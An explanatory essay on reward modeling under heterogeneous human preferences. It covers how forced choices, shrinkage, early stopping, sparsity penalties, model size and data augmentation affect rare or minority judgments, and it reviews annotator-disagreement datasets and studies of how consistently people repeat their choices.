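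Three-way choices can also reveal groups with opposite preferences. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) describes each answer by features, such as length and humor, and each person by the weights they put on those features. If half the population has one set of weights and the other half has exactly the opposite weights, people split 50–50 on every pair of answers, whatever the weights are. Forced choices therefore can't show whether the groups disagree about length, humor or nothing at all.

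If half of people assign utilities of −2, 0 and 2 to a short, a medium and a long answer, and the other half reverse the order, people still split evenly between any two of the answers. But when all three are available, only 12% choose the medium one, compared with 33% if nobody cared about length.

A theorem that Chidambaram and colleagues take from econometrics shows that, with unlimited people, one choice among three options from each person is enough to identify the whole distribution of weights. The theorem assumes that choices follow the three-option version of Bradley-Terry, that the answers' features vary widely enough, that extreme weights are not too common, and that people's weights are unrelated to the answers they see. The last assumption is likely to fail on a site like Arena, where visitors write their own prompts.

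The alternative is to collect many different pairwise choices from each person. This requires at least as many comparisons as there are weights, and the person's choice probability for each comparison, not just a single choice. Nineteen comparisons from one person can't determine the thousands of weights in the last layer of a large reward model.

Chidambaram and colleagues also tested three-way choices on simulated people with three personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each person made one choice between phrases from a personality test, and an algorithm sorted the people into groups and trained a language model for each. The table shows how accurately the best of these models predicted each personality's preferences:

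| Training data | Personality 1 | Its opposite | Personality 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| choices between two | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| choices among three | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| more data, with known personalities | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Three-way choices helped with the opposed personalities, but the results were still far worse than when the groups were known. A theorem about unlimited data doesn't guarantee that a particular algorithm will find the groups in a finite sample.

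Three-way choices can reveal that opposite tastes exist, but one choice per person can't show whether those tastes last. If each person switched at random between loving and hating long answers, the data would look the same as if there were two groups with fixed tastes. A developer has to ask the same people again to tell these cases apart.

### How many repeats average utility requires

Even a perfect measurement of persistent disagreement doesn't show which side cares more. Suppose 20% of people pick answer A over answer B 90% of the time, and the other 80% pick A 40% of the time. Each answer then wins half the comparisons. If everyone's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model on the same utility scale, a person's utility gap is proportional to the log-odds of their choices. The average log-odds are 0.2 × 2.197 − 0.8 × 0.405 = 0.115, so A would have the higher average utility.

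Swapping the two answers' names gives a second population, in which B has the devoted minority and the higher average utility. Even if each person chooses twice, the two populations produce identical data, with 29% picking A both times, 29% picking B both times, and 42% picking each once. A third choice from each person distinguishes them, because 19.7% pick A all three times in the original population and 17.3% do in the swapped one.

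Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, prove that the number of repeats needed in general grows in proportion to log(1/Δ), where Δ is the smallest difference in average utility between any two options. They also prove that no method can improve on this logarithmic growth. With d choices per person, a researcher can learn the first d moments of the distribution of people's choice probabilities, such as its mean, variance and skewness. Average utility depends on all the moments, so some error always remains, but it shrinks exponentially as d increases.

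The obvious method, which estimates each person's utility gap from their choices and averages the estimates, needs far more repeats. Because utilities run from 0 to 1, it lowers any estimate above 1 to 1. For someone whose true gap is 1, this removes the overestimates but leaves the underestimates, so the average comes out too low. This bias shrinks only in proportion to 1/√d, so a Δ ten times smaller can require 100 times as many repeats.

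A better method uses the series

log(p / (1 − p)) = Σ [pᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ] / k, summed over k = 1, 2, 3, …,

where p is the probability that the person picks A. Since pᵏ is the probability of picking A k times in a row, a researcher can estimate each term without bias by checking whether the person's first k choices were all A or all B. Stopping after d terms leaves an exponentially small error. Suppose people pick an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 in 88% of comparisons. Aiyer and Shao's error bound then implies that 25 repeats keep the bias below an eighth of Δ when Δ is 0.1, and 40 repeats do so when Δ is 0.01.

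Most people don't need to answer that often. In a randomized version, the researcher randomly draws a number of repeats for each person, usually a small one, and gives extra weight to the terms that only long series provide. The average number of repeats per person stays bounded however small Δ is, and ranged from 1 to 2.24 in one set of simulations. The number of people still has to grow roughly in proportion to 1/Δ².

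Collecting even a few true repeats would be a change from current practice. Aiyer and Shao note that an early Arena dataset had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, or fewer than three each on average, and a vote on a new prompt doesn't count as a repeat. Their tests simulated all the repeated choices, sometimes from scores fitted to Arena votes. Real people would probably remember a question long before the 25th repeat. The method also treats consistency as a sign of strong preference, so it would mistake a careful annotator's mild preference for a strong one.

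### Whether simplicity can settle the matter

All these methods assume something about how preferences lead to choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that such assumptions would be necessary even with complete knowledge of a person's behavior, and that favoring simple explanations can't replace them. They model a person as a set of goals and a planner that turns goals into actions. The same behavior fits a mostly sensible planner with the person's real goals, a planner that ignores goals, and a self-defeating planner with the opposite goals. Reversing both the goals and the planner takes very little extra code, so the explanation with the opposite goals is almost as simple as the one with the real goals. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less formally, that the sensible explanation is more complex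 than the absurd ones because it has to specify which human habits are mistakes.

The informal step is doubtful, because real goals and biases may be complicated and still be the shortest description of human behavior. The absurd explanations would then be slightly longer. A similar argument would suggest that simplicity can't help physicists separate the laws of nature from the universe's starting conditions, which many people would find hard to accept. But this objection shows only that simplicity might work, and the reversed goals remain a close competitor. Bradley-Terry excludes them by assuming that people usually choose what they prefer, but it doesn't determine which choices are mistakes. When 80% of anonymous choices favor detail, "everyone prefers detail but often errs" fits as well as "a fifth of people prefer brevity", and the first explanation needs only one set of preferences.

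## How scarce data, small models and regularization erase exceptions

Underfitting is often a side effect of guarding against estimation error. A model that fits a small dataset too closely learns its random noise, so developers regularize the model by penalizing large weights, stopping training early or favoring simpler fits in other ways. Regularization causes shrinkage, which moves each estimated effect toward zero or toward the population average. Shrinkage is strongest where data is scarce, so it affects rare exceptions most.

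### What a penalty does to a rare exception

Suppose a reward model already fits the usual preference and only has to learn an exception, which applies to a share p of the comparisons. Let b be the exception's true size and c the model's estimate of it. If the model minimizes squared error and the usual preference stays fixed, the part of the average loss that depends on c is ½p(b − c)². The factor p appears because only that share of the comparisons contains information about the exception.

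A squared penalty of strength L adds ½Lc² to the loss. At the minimum, p(b − c) = Lc, so

c = b × p / (p + L).

An absolute-value penalty adds L|c| instead. It pulls just as hard on a small estimate as on a large one, so for a positive b it removes a fixed amount:

c = b − L/p, or 0 if that is negative.

With b = 1 and L = 0.05, the model keeps this much of the exception:

| Share of the data | Squared penalty | Absolute-value penalty |
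|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 0.17 | 0 |

The exception is equally large in every row, and only its frequency changes.

A model that learns part of an exception may still rank the answers wrongly. In the urgent-prompt example, the score gap on ordinary prompts is 1.39 in favor of detail, but everyone wants the brief answer on urgent prompts. With the Bradley-Terry loss and a squared penalty of strength L, the best correction c for urgent prompts solves pσ(1.39 + c) = −Lc, where p is the share of urgent prompts in the data. If p and L are both 0.05, the gap on urgent prompts falls only to 0.71, so the model predicts that 67% of people want the detailed answer there, when nobody does. At this penalty, urgent prompts would have to make up more than about 14% of the data for the model to rank the brief answer first.

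Because L is measured against the average loss, collecting ten times as much data with the same mix of prompts changes none of these numbers. If the developer keeps the total penalty, λ = nL, fixed as the number of comparisons n grows, the squared-error formula becomes c = b × m / (m + λ), where m = np is the number of comparisons that show the exception. The model then recovers more of the exception as data grows, and how much it recovers depends on the number of urgent comparisons, not their share.

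### One person's taste

A model that knows who is choosing faces a similar problem. Suppose a person's taste for detail differs from the average by d. Across people, these deviations have variance v, and each comparison measures d with a noise variance of s². If the model keeps a share k of the deviation it measures after n comparisons, its expected squared error is

(1 − k)² × v + k² × s²/n.

The first term is the cost of ignoring real differences between people, and the second is the cost of believing noise. The sum is smallest at

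k = nt / (nt + 1), where t = v/s² is the signal-to-noise ratio.

The table uses t = 0.05, an illustrative value at which the noise in one comparison has 20 times the variance of people's real differences. Errors are in units of v, so a model that predicts the average for everyone has an error of 1. The rows for 19 and 67 comparisons match the median annotators in PRISM and Community Alignment.

| Comparisons | Share kept (k) | Error with shrinkage | Error without shrinkage |
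|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 4.00 |
| 15 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 1.33 |
| 19 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 1.05 |
| 67 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| 200 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

If the average person favors detail by 0.5 and one person favors brevity by 1, that person's deviation from the average is −1.5. After five comparisons, the model's estimate for this person averages 0.5 − 0.20 × 1.5 = +0.2, so it would still give them detailed answers. After 15 comparisons, the estimate averages −0.14, which correctly favors brevity. A pooled reward model keeps none of the deviation, so it would continue to favor detail.

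### Why shrinkage usually helps

The last column of the table shows why developers accept this. With five comparisons, the unshrunk estimate, which uses only the person's own choices, has four times the error of assuming the person is average. It becomes more accurate than that assumption only after 20 comparisons.

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives a more extreme example, in which three answers have true scores of 1, 0 and 0. The dataset contains 1,000 comparisons of the first answer with the second, but only one of the first with the third. The third answer has a 27% chance of winning that comparison. If it does, training without a penalty raises its score without limit, because a wider gap always fits the single result a little better. A language model trained on these scores would learn to give the third answer, which is worse than the first.

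Zhu and colleagues prove that, for any dataset size above 500 comparisons, there is a problem with three answers that has at least a 9% chance of producing an arbitrarily large loss. In their example, one pair of answers is rare, and each of the n comparisons has a 1/n chance of involving it. About 37% of datasets contain that pair exactly once, and the worse answer wins in 27% of those, so about 10% of all datasets contain a single, misleading comparison of the pair. A model can't distinguish this fluke from a genuine exception that appeared once.

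Shrinkage increases the expected error for people with the most unusual tastes, though. With five comparisons and t = 0.05, it reduces the expected error for anyone whose taste lies within 2.4 standard deviations of the average, which is all but 1.4% of people if tastes follow a normal distribution. With 15 comparisons, about 7% of people would be better off without it. The average error across everyone does not show this harm.

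### Stopping early

Training changes scores in small steps, so stopping early leaves slow-moving scores close to where they started. Zhu and colleagues prove that if every answer has its own score and all scores start equal, the first step makes the gap between two answers' scores proportional to the difference in their net wins (wins minus losses). An answer that wins 520 of 1,000 comparisons has 40 net wins, while one that wins 9 of 10 has 8. After one step, the first answer ranks higher, though full training would reverse the order if both had faced the same opponents.

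The squared-error example shows how an exception emerges over a longer run. Starting from c = 0, T steps of size η give

c = b × (1 − (1 − ηp)^T), which is close to b × (1 − e^(−ηpT)) when the steps are small.

With ηT = 20, the model has learned 100% of an exception that makes up 50% of the data, 86% of one that makes up 10%, and 18% of one that makes up 1%. A squared penalty of 1/20 = 0.05 gives almost the same result for the 1% exception. Common optimizers such as Adam rescale the steps for each weight, which can partly offset the disadvantage of rare patterns.

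For reward models built on language models, short training probably does far more than penalties to erase exceptions. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained for one pass over the data with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and a weight decay of 10⁻³, which are ordinary settings. In the usual form of their optimizer, weight decay multiplies the weights by 1 − 10⁻⁸ at each step, so it shrinks them by only 0.0005% over the 500 steps of their longest runs.

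Developers train reward models for only one pass through the data because, according to Zhu and colleagues, OpenAI researchers reported in 2022 that further passes could raise the loss on new comparisons. A second pass can let a large model memorize individual choices, including mistaken ones. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters began to overfit after one or two passes.

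Zhu and colleagues' remedy allows longer training by moving the label for each recorded choice part of the way toward the model's prediction after every pass. In their analysis, if the size of this move is well chosen, the scores of common pairs settle before the labels have changed much. For rare pairs, the labels drift to 50–50 first, so the scores stay nearly equal. In tests with language models, they moved each label 70% of the way after every pass, and the loss on new comparisons kept falling. But they generated the test labels with a single 6-billion-parameter reward model plus random error, so the data contained no minority judgments that the procedure could erase. In real data, the same procedure would treat a genuine but rare preference as noise.

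### Keeping only a few features

An absolute-value penalty is attractive when an answer has thousands of features and comparisons are few, because it sets most weights to exactly zero. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025) analyzes a reward that is a weighted sum of d features, of which only k matter. With n comparisons, a method that ignores this sparsity can't get its error below roughly d/n, while one that uses it can reach k log(d/k)/n. If 100 of 2,048 features matter, k log(d/k) is about 300, so ignoring constants, the second method would need about a seventh of the data to reach the same error.

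Finding the best k features exactly requires trying every combination. Yao and colleagues prove that the absolute-value penalty comes close, with an error of about k log(d)/n, if the features don't overlap too much. The penalty should shrink in proportion to 1/√n as data accumulates.

They tested this on human comparisons by training only the last layer of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, which has 2,048 weights. The penalty kept 92 weights (about 4.5%) with 800 comparisons and 154 (7.5%) with 3,200. It raised accuracy on new comparisons by at least 3% when they trained only the last layer, and by 0.9% when they trained the whole model. These accuracy gains are averages over all comparisons, so they don't show whether the discarded weights mattered for particular people or situations.

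A rough calculation suggests how an exception could disappear. Suppose one feature marked urgent prompts, and the model otherwise predicted that the more detailed answer would win 80% of the time on them. The penalty would leave that feature's weight at zero unless 0.8p exceeded L, where p is the share of comparisons with urgent prompts and L is the penalty's strength. Yao and colleagues set L at 0.5/√n, so the dataset would need at least 18 urgent comparisons out of 800, or 36 out of 3,200. Real language models rarely devote a single feature to one condition, so discarding 95% of the features may do less harm than this calculation suggests.

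The assumption that few features matter is also more plausible for one person than for a population. Yao and colleagues give the example of someone who chooses a smartphone mainly by its price, camera and interface. If ten groups of people each care about five things that no other group cares about, a pooled model needs 50 features. When a feature matters to only 2% of people, its weight in the pooled average is roughly 2% of its weight for those people, so it is among the first features dropped.

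### How slowly more data helps

In a new scaling study, Aouad and colleagues measured the average benefit of extra comparisons. They took 1,000 prompts from Arena, generated 300 pairs of answers to each, and had a 70-billion-parameter reward model choose the better answer in each pair. They then trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. Each model picked the best of up to 8,192 answers to each new prompt, and the 70-billion-parameter model scored the picks.

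At the best number of candidates, the gain over a random answer rose roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. This curve explained 95% to 99% of the variation in every setting tested: all three model sizes with error-free labels, and the two smaller sizes with random errors added. If gains were exactly proportional to √(log M), 500 times as many comparisons would raise them by only 40%.

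The theory behind the curve treats training as a search for the best answer among those the data covers. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, and the best of many random draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. The average gain therefore can't exceed

√(2 log(1 + 2pM))

standard deviations of answer quality, where p is the chance that an answer is relevant to a given prompt.

Aouad and colleagues use the same p for all prompts, but unusual prompts presumably have less relevant data. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises this ceiling from 3.1 to 4.7 if p is 10%, and from 1.3 to 3.6 if p is 0.1%. More data might therefore help most on rare kinds of prompts, and an average dominated by common prompts would understate the benefit.

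The experiment doesn't test this, because it reports the average gain over 128 varied prompts and contains no minority judgments. Even when Aouad and colleagues added enough random error to change a third of the labels, the labels still reflected one model's preferences.

### When larger models learn exceptions

RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of answers, comes closer to measuring exceptions. The better answer has the more appealing style in its easy pairs, while the worse answer does in its hard pairs. A model that simply favors longer, well-formatted answers will do well on the easy pairs and badly on the hard ones.

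Liu and colleagues trained Skywork-Reward-V2 models of several sizes on the same 26 million pairs. In *PaTaRM*, Jian, Ruan and colleagues (2025) trained two conventional reward models on a much smaller dataset, as baselines for a different method. The table also includes two older reward models that Liu and colleagues tested.

| Reward model | Parameters | Easy pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
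| Skywork-V2 (Qwen3) | 0.6 billion | 90.3% | 54.8% |
| Skywork-V2 (Qwen3) | 1.7 billion | 93.0% | 59.7% |
| Skywork-V2 (Qwen3) | 4 billion | 92.1% | 67.9% |
| Skywork-V2 (Qwen3) | 8 billion | 91.9% | 70.1% |
| Skywork-V2 (Llama 3.1) | 8 billion | 97.0% | 86.5% |
| Jian and colleagues' baseline (Qwen3) | 8 billion | 84.6% | 56.2% |
| Jian and colleagues' baseline (Qwen3) | 14 billion | 85.8% | 56.2% |
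| INF-ORM (Llama 3.1) | 70 billion | 92.1% | 54.0% |
| Nemotron reward model | 340 billion | 81.0% | 56.1% |

Among the Skywork models built on Qwen3, accuracy barely changed with size on easy pairs but rose 15 points on hard ones. The smallest model had learned the usual pattern about as well as the largest but did little better than chance on the exceptions. Another benchmark includes questions with several equally good answers, which a reward model should score about the same. On those questions, accuracy rose from 34.0% for the smallest of these models to 72.9% for the largest.

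Larger models don't always do better on hard pairs. The 70- and 340-billion-parameter models, which their developers trained on other data, did about as well on them as the 0.6-billion-parameter Skywork model. In Jian and colleagues' experiment, going from 8 to 14 billion parameters raised accuracy on a general benchmark from 86.3% to 89.9% but left accuracy on hard pairs unchanged. Perhaps a larger model can represent more exceptions but learns them only if the data contains enough examples, though the studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this. The starting model matters too, since two Skywork models of the same size differed by 16 points.

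Training on a small preference dataset may even make a model worse at recognizing exceptions. When Jian and colleagues asked the original Qwen3 models to judge the answers, they got 62.8% and 64.9% of hard pairs right, more than the reward models trained from them. On easy pairs, they did worse than the reward models, getting 79.5% and 81.0% right. The original models wrote out their judgments, whereas the reward models only produced a score, so training isn't the only difference. Training on this data also doesn't have to reduce accuracy on hard pairs. Jian and colleagues' own method, which trains a model to write out criteria before scoring, reached 74.7% on hard pairs with 8 billion parameters and the same data.

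These benchmarks are limited evidence about exceptions. A small model may fail on a hard pair because it doesn't know which answer is correct, rather than because it can't represent the exception. The exceptions in these benchmarks are also cases where an appealing style hides a worse answer, not cases where a minority prefers a different style.

Very small models seem to have trouble serving several purposes at once. Pan (2025), in *Tiny Reward Models*, trained separate 400-million-parameter models to judge chat, reasoning and safety, and compared them with one model of the same size trained on everything:

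| Model | Chat | Reasoning | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| three specialists, 400 million each | 78.8% | 91.2% | 89.3% | 86.4% |
| one model for everything, 400 million | 71.0% | 76.7% | 79.2% | 75.6% |
| three specialists, 150 million each | 73.5% | 83.3% | 78.4% | 78.4% |

The three 150-million-parameter specialists outperformed the larger all-purpose model overall. The all-purpose model may have lacked capacity, but each specialist could also use the training settings that best suited its domain. The best specialists for reasoning used a method that restricts how far training can change the model, so regularization helped there. Pan also tried averaging the specialists' weights, but the averaged model didn't work well in every domain. All these figures measure accuracy by subject, and none compares annotators with different preferences.

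*Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) compares the average scores that eight leading reward models gave to different demographic groups and finds significant gaps in all eight. The smallest relative gaps were in a 340-billion-parameter model and an 8-billion-parameter one, which doesn't suggest a simple effect of size. Unequal average scores also don't show whether a model predicts each group's choices correctly. None of these size comparisons kept the data fixed and tested whether a larger model was better at predicting a minority's choices.

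### Stretching a small dataset

Developers can also generate more comparisons from existing ones. Tao, Du and Li (*Limited Preference Data?*, 2025) started with 1,000 human comparisons and converted each answer into an embedding, the list of numbers a language model uses to represent it. They trained a small network to compress and reconstruct these embeddings, added random noise to the compressed versions, and turned the results into new pairs with the original labels.

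Adding synthetic pairs worked well on average. Expanding the data eightfold raised the quality of the best of 16 answers from 1.43 to 2.20, as scored by another reward model. When a language model wrote new answers and a reward model labeled them, the score reached at most 1.93, and generating the data took 18 times as long. Tao and colleagues prove that a synthetic pair keeps roughly the same quality gap as the original, up to an error that grows with the added noise. The guarantee is therefore weakest for pairs that were nearly tied.

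But the new pairs are variations on the old ones. If 10 of the 1,000 original comparisons involve urgent prompts, expanding the data eightfold yields about 80 out of 8,000, which is still 1%. If two of the original ten were mistakes, about 16 of the 80 would be wrong. The method can't create an exception that the original comparisons lack. Tao and colleagues didn't test rare judgments separately.

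Automatic cleaning can remove exceptions from the data. Liu and colleagues' pipeline discarded pairs if human checkers or AI models judged the recorded choice to be wrong. They trained an experimental model on the 26 million remaining pairs plus many of the discarded ones with the choice reversed. This raised its average score on seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6, so many of the original labels were probably mistakes. But where a label reflected a real difference in taste, reversing it would replace a minority's preference with the majority's.

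Reweighting instead makes an exception count for more. In the squared-error example, giving each exceptional comparison 11 times its usual weight raises the exception's share from 1% to 10%, and a squared penalty then keeps 0.67 of the exception instead of 0.17. The exceptional comparisons are still few, and any mistakes in them also count 11 times as much.

*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to learn such weights. A developer supplies a small set of trusted comparisons from the target domain. The method calculates how the trained model's loss on that set would change if each training comparison counted slightly more or less, adjusts the weights accordingly, and trains again.

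Driss and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter reward model on 155,577 Arena votes and tested it on questions in science, technology and mathematics. With equal weights, the loss was 0.663, barely better than the 0.693 from always guessing 50–50. Learned weights lowered it to 0.557, and also helped when the team trained models with up to 7 billion parameters.

With a fixed number of comparisons from the target domain, the method worked best when only 250 of them were used to set the weights and the rest served as ordinary training data. The method could therefore help with minority judgments, where comparisons are scarce, but the experiments targeted subject areas and expert-level prompts. To protect a minority, the developer would first have to identify its members and collect some of their choices. If the target set instead reflected the majority, the method could give the minority's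 votes less weight, much as it did with votes that Arena suspected of coming from bots.

Reweighting also works only if the model's input shows when the exception applies. Suppose the urgency mark is missing, and the developer gives the 5% of comparisons that are urgent 12 times their usual weight. The brief answer then wins just over half of the weighted comparisons, so the model ranks it first on every prompt, including the ordinary ones where 80% of people want detail.

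A developer who knows which group each annotator belongs to can avoid this problem by training separate models. *PAFO* (2026) describes a reward model trained on everyone's comparisons as oriented toward the majority, and continues training a separate copy on each minority group's comparisons. When a group is small, the developer still has to decide when to stop, because too little training leaves the copy close to the majority and too much fits it to the mistakes of a few people.

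## What annotators disagree about, and how much of it is stable

A developer can protect a minority's judgments only if the data records who made each choice, and doing so makes sense only if those people would choose the same way again. A few datasets keep every annotator's label, so researchers can study what people disagree about. Far fewer studies have the same person answer the same question twice.

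### PRISM and Community Alignment

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), including samples matched to the UK and US censuses. Participants described their backgrounds and what they wanted from AI, then each held about six conversations with models drawn from a pool of 21. Two conversations could be about anything, two had to touch on the participant's values, and two had to concern something controversial in their community. Up to four models answered each opening prompt, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as 1 to 100. The top-rated model then continued the conversation, offering two answers per turn.

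Survey participants broadly agreed that AI should be factual, fluent and helpful, with average importance ratings of 86 to 89 out of 100. They seemed to differ on whether an AI should reflect their own values, which they rated 54 on average, with a standard deviation of 26.

PRISM is less useful for studying disagreement about particular answers, because participants wrote their own prompts and rarely judged the same pair. But seven religious and seven irreligious people all asked whether God exists, and Kirk and colleagues found that differences between people persisted even on shared prompts like this one. They also estimated that the most popular model in the US sample would be a participant's favorite only 45% of the time when shown beside three randomly chosen models. That figure reflects differences in taste, but also differences between prompts and chance variation in what each model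 wrote.

Community Alignment, the dataset introduced in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, has more overlap between annotators, with at least ten people judging each of 2,582 prompts. Its 3,603 annotators in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India chose the best of four answers, both to their own prompts and to prompts the researchers supplied. The median annotator contributed 67 comparisons, compared with 19 in PRISM. Annotators explained 44% of their choices.

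For Community Alignment, the researchers asked a language model to write four answers representing diverse values. Sets written this way included an answer reflecting traditional values 60% of the time, compared with 15% when they drew four answers from the model in the ordinary way. When a set has no such answer, people who want one can't show that preference, however many comparisons they make. But annotators may disagree more about these deliberately varied answers than about the ones an assistant would normally give.

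The same team asked 15,000 people in the five countries to choose among answers it had picked to express contrasting values. People's average choices varied widely within every country. Some of that spread would appear even if people had no stable values. Each person saw about seven prompts on each of the two main value dimensions, if the two were equally common. If people chose at random among a traditional, a balanced and a secular answer (scored 0, 0.5 and 1), their averages would have a standard deviation of about 0.15.

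### Ten causes of disagreement

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies disagreement on ordinary chatbot requests, using the individual labels behind two datasets whose makers had previously released only combined ones. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers and could report a tie, a slight preference or a significant one. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers derived preferences for about 12,000 pairs from the differences in score.

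A pair counted as diverging if annotators disagreed about which answer was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. Annotators had significant preferences on both sides in 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

To find out why annotators disagree, the team read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and identified ten causes, which they grouped into four classes. Three of them then independently labeled 50 new pairs from each dataset and reached moderate agreement (a Cohen's kappa of about 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Disagreement over one pair can have several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

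| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Style | length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | the model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | two kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
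| Errors | false or broken answers | 14% | 24% |

Length was the most common cause of disagreement. One model wrote 356 words on whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and another wrote 53. Annotators also disagreed when a prompt was underspecified and had more than one reasonable reading. When a user told a model to pretend to be a database server, one answer described the server and the other displayed its command prompt. The number of disagreements about safety depends heavily on the prompts. MultiPref probably has so many because some of its prompts come from a dataset designed to provoke harmful answers.

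Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste rather than annotator error. The table supports part of this, since at least three quarters of the diverging pairs had no error in the answers that could explain the split. But the taxonomy's causes describe how the answers differ, and nobody asked the annotators to choose again. If four people split over the necklace answers, the taxonomy can't show whether two of them always like detail or all four find the choice close.

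### How reward models score contested pairs

If people split evenly over which of two answers is better, a reward model should give both similar scores. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training reward models from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using either the majority label or every individual label. They also tested two large public reward models.

They measured how well a small score gap identifies contested pairs, meaning those with significant preferences on both sides. They used AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen contested pair has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen uncontested one, so guessing gives 0.5. Their own single-score models got between 0.44 and 0.49, and the public models, with 27 and 70 billion parameters, got 0.49 and 0.40. Score gaps were therefore not useful for detecting disagreement, even though the same models predicted individual choices with 64%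 to 68% accuracy.

Training on every annotator's label mostly made the models less confident in general. It should have helped, because the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the score gap matches the split among annotators. On MultiPref pairs where annotators agreed, the average predicted probability for the answer the model scored higher fell from 79% to 67%. On pairs that most annotators called ties, it fell from 66% to 58%. A model has to learn from other prompts which kinds of pairs divide people, and the models apparently didn't learn this from about 10,000 pairs.

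The text does contain some of the necessary information. Zhang and colleagues trained another model to predict a mean and a variance for each answer, using all the labels, including ties and preference strength. It modestly raised AUROC, to 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, without losing accuracy. A model that predicted the full distribution of 1-to-5 scores reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2, also a modest gain.

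Language models used as judges had the same problem. One judge named a winner in 74% of MultiPref pairs where annotators disagreed and 73% of pairs where they agreed. When people disagreed about whether a model should comply or refuse, the judge chose the complying answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. A developer who used it for evaluation would unknowingly favor compliance in these cases.

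### Real and synthetic disagreement

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured disagreement in three datasets used to test personalized reward models. Reddit TL;DR contains human comparisons of summaries, and the study kept only those from the five most active annotators. In P-SOUPS, which is synthetic, language models produced and judged answers according to opposing preferences about expertise, informativeness and style. Personal-LLM uses eight existing reward models to simulate users.

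| Dataset | Users | Pairs with any dissent | Pairs with at least 30% dissent | How often the majority matches each user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 5 people | 49% | 27% | 81–87% |
| P-SOUPS | 6 simulated users | 100% | 98% | 51–59% |
| Personal-LLM | 8 reward models | 87% | 16% | 33–93% |

The share of pairs with any dissent overstates how common disagreement is, because one dissenter is enough for a pair to count. With five people, at least 30% dissent means a three-to-two split. If all five judged every TL;DR pair, 27% of pairs split three to two and 22% split four to one, so two randomly chosen people disagreed only 25% of the time. In Personal-LLM, one reward model disagrees with the majority on 67% of pairs, and that model alone accounts for most of the contested share.

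Even the TL;DR figures don't show that any annotator has distinctive tastes. Suppose all five annotators want the same things, choose at random on the 42% of pairs that are close, and make mistakes 3.6% of the time on the rest. They would split three to two on 27% of pairs and four to one on 22%, as in the data. Each would match the majority about 85% of the time, as Dong and colleagues also found. Real differences in taste could produce the same numbers.

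The simulated users in the synthetic datasets never contradict themselves, so inconsistency can't explain their disagreements. Dong and colleagues list consistency in the human data as unknown, but doubt that it exceeds 0.9. Inconsistency limits how much a personalized model can gain. If someone repeats a share r of their choices when asked again, a model that knows only their stable tendencies can predict at most (1 + √(2r − 1))/2 of those choices on average. At r = 0.9, the limit is 95%, about 8 to 14 points above the majority vote on TL;DR. At r = 0.74, it is 85%, which leaves almost no room for improvement. On P-SOUPS, a perfect model could gain more than 40 points over the majority vote.

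Success on P-SOUPS shows that a method can separate users who consistently oppose each other on almost every question. This is a useful test, but it doesn't show how much real users would benefit. Dong and colleagues found the largest differences between personalization methods, up to 36%, where users strongly disagreed.

### How often people contradict themselves

The most direct evidence on chatbot answers comes from a small study in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, where ten people repeated 68% of their choices after three days. They were more consistent when their preferences were stronger, repeating 74% of choices they had called "much better" and 59% of those they had called "slightly better". The researchers selected pairs with substantial differences, so consistency might be lower for ordinary pairs. However, a move to "about the same" apparently counted as a change, so outright reversals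 would be rarer than these figures suggest.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger study on a different subject, in which participants decided which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The analysis covered 404 people who passed every attention check and completed three to five sessions, each of which included the same six comparisons twice. Depending on the comparison, people departed from their own usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when some characteristics favored one patient and some favored the other. At those rates, two answers from the same person to the same comparison would differ at most 11% to 32% of the time.

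Some of these changes may have been improvements. Keswani and colleagues fitted a decision model to each person's choices in each session. Some people's models became simpler over time and relied on fewer characteristics, while others varied with no clear direction. People can change an answer because they have thought harder about the question or because they are tired, and a count of changes doesn't distinguish between these reasons.

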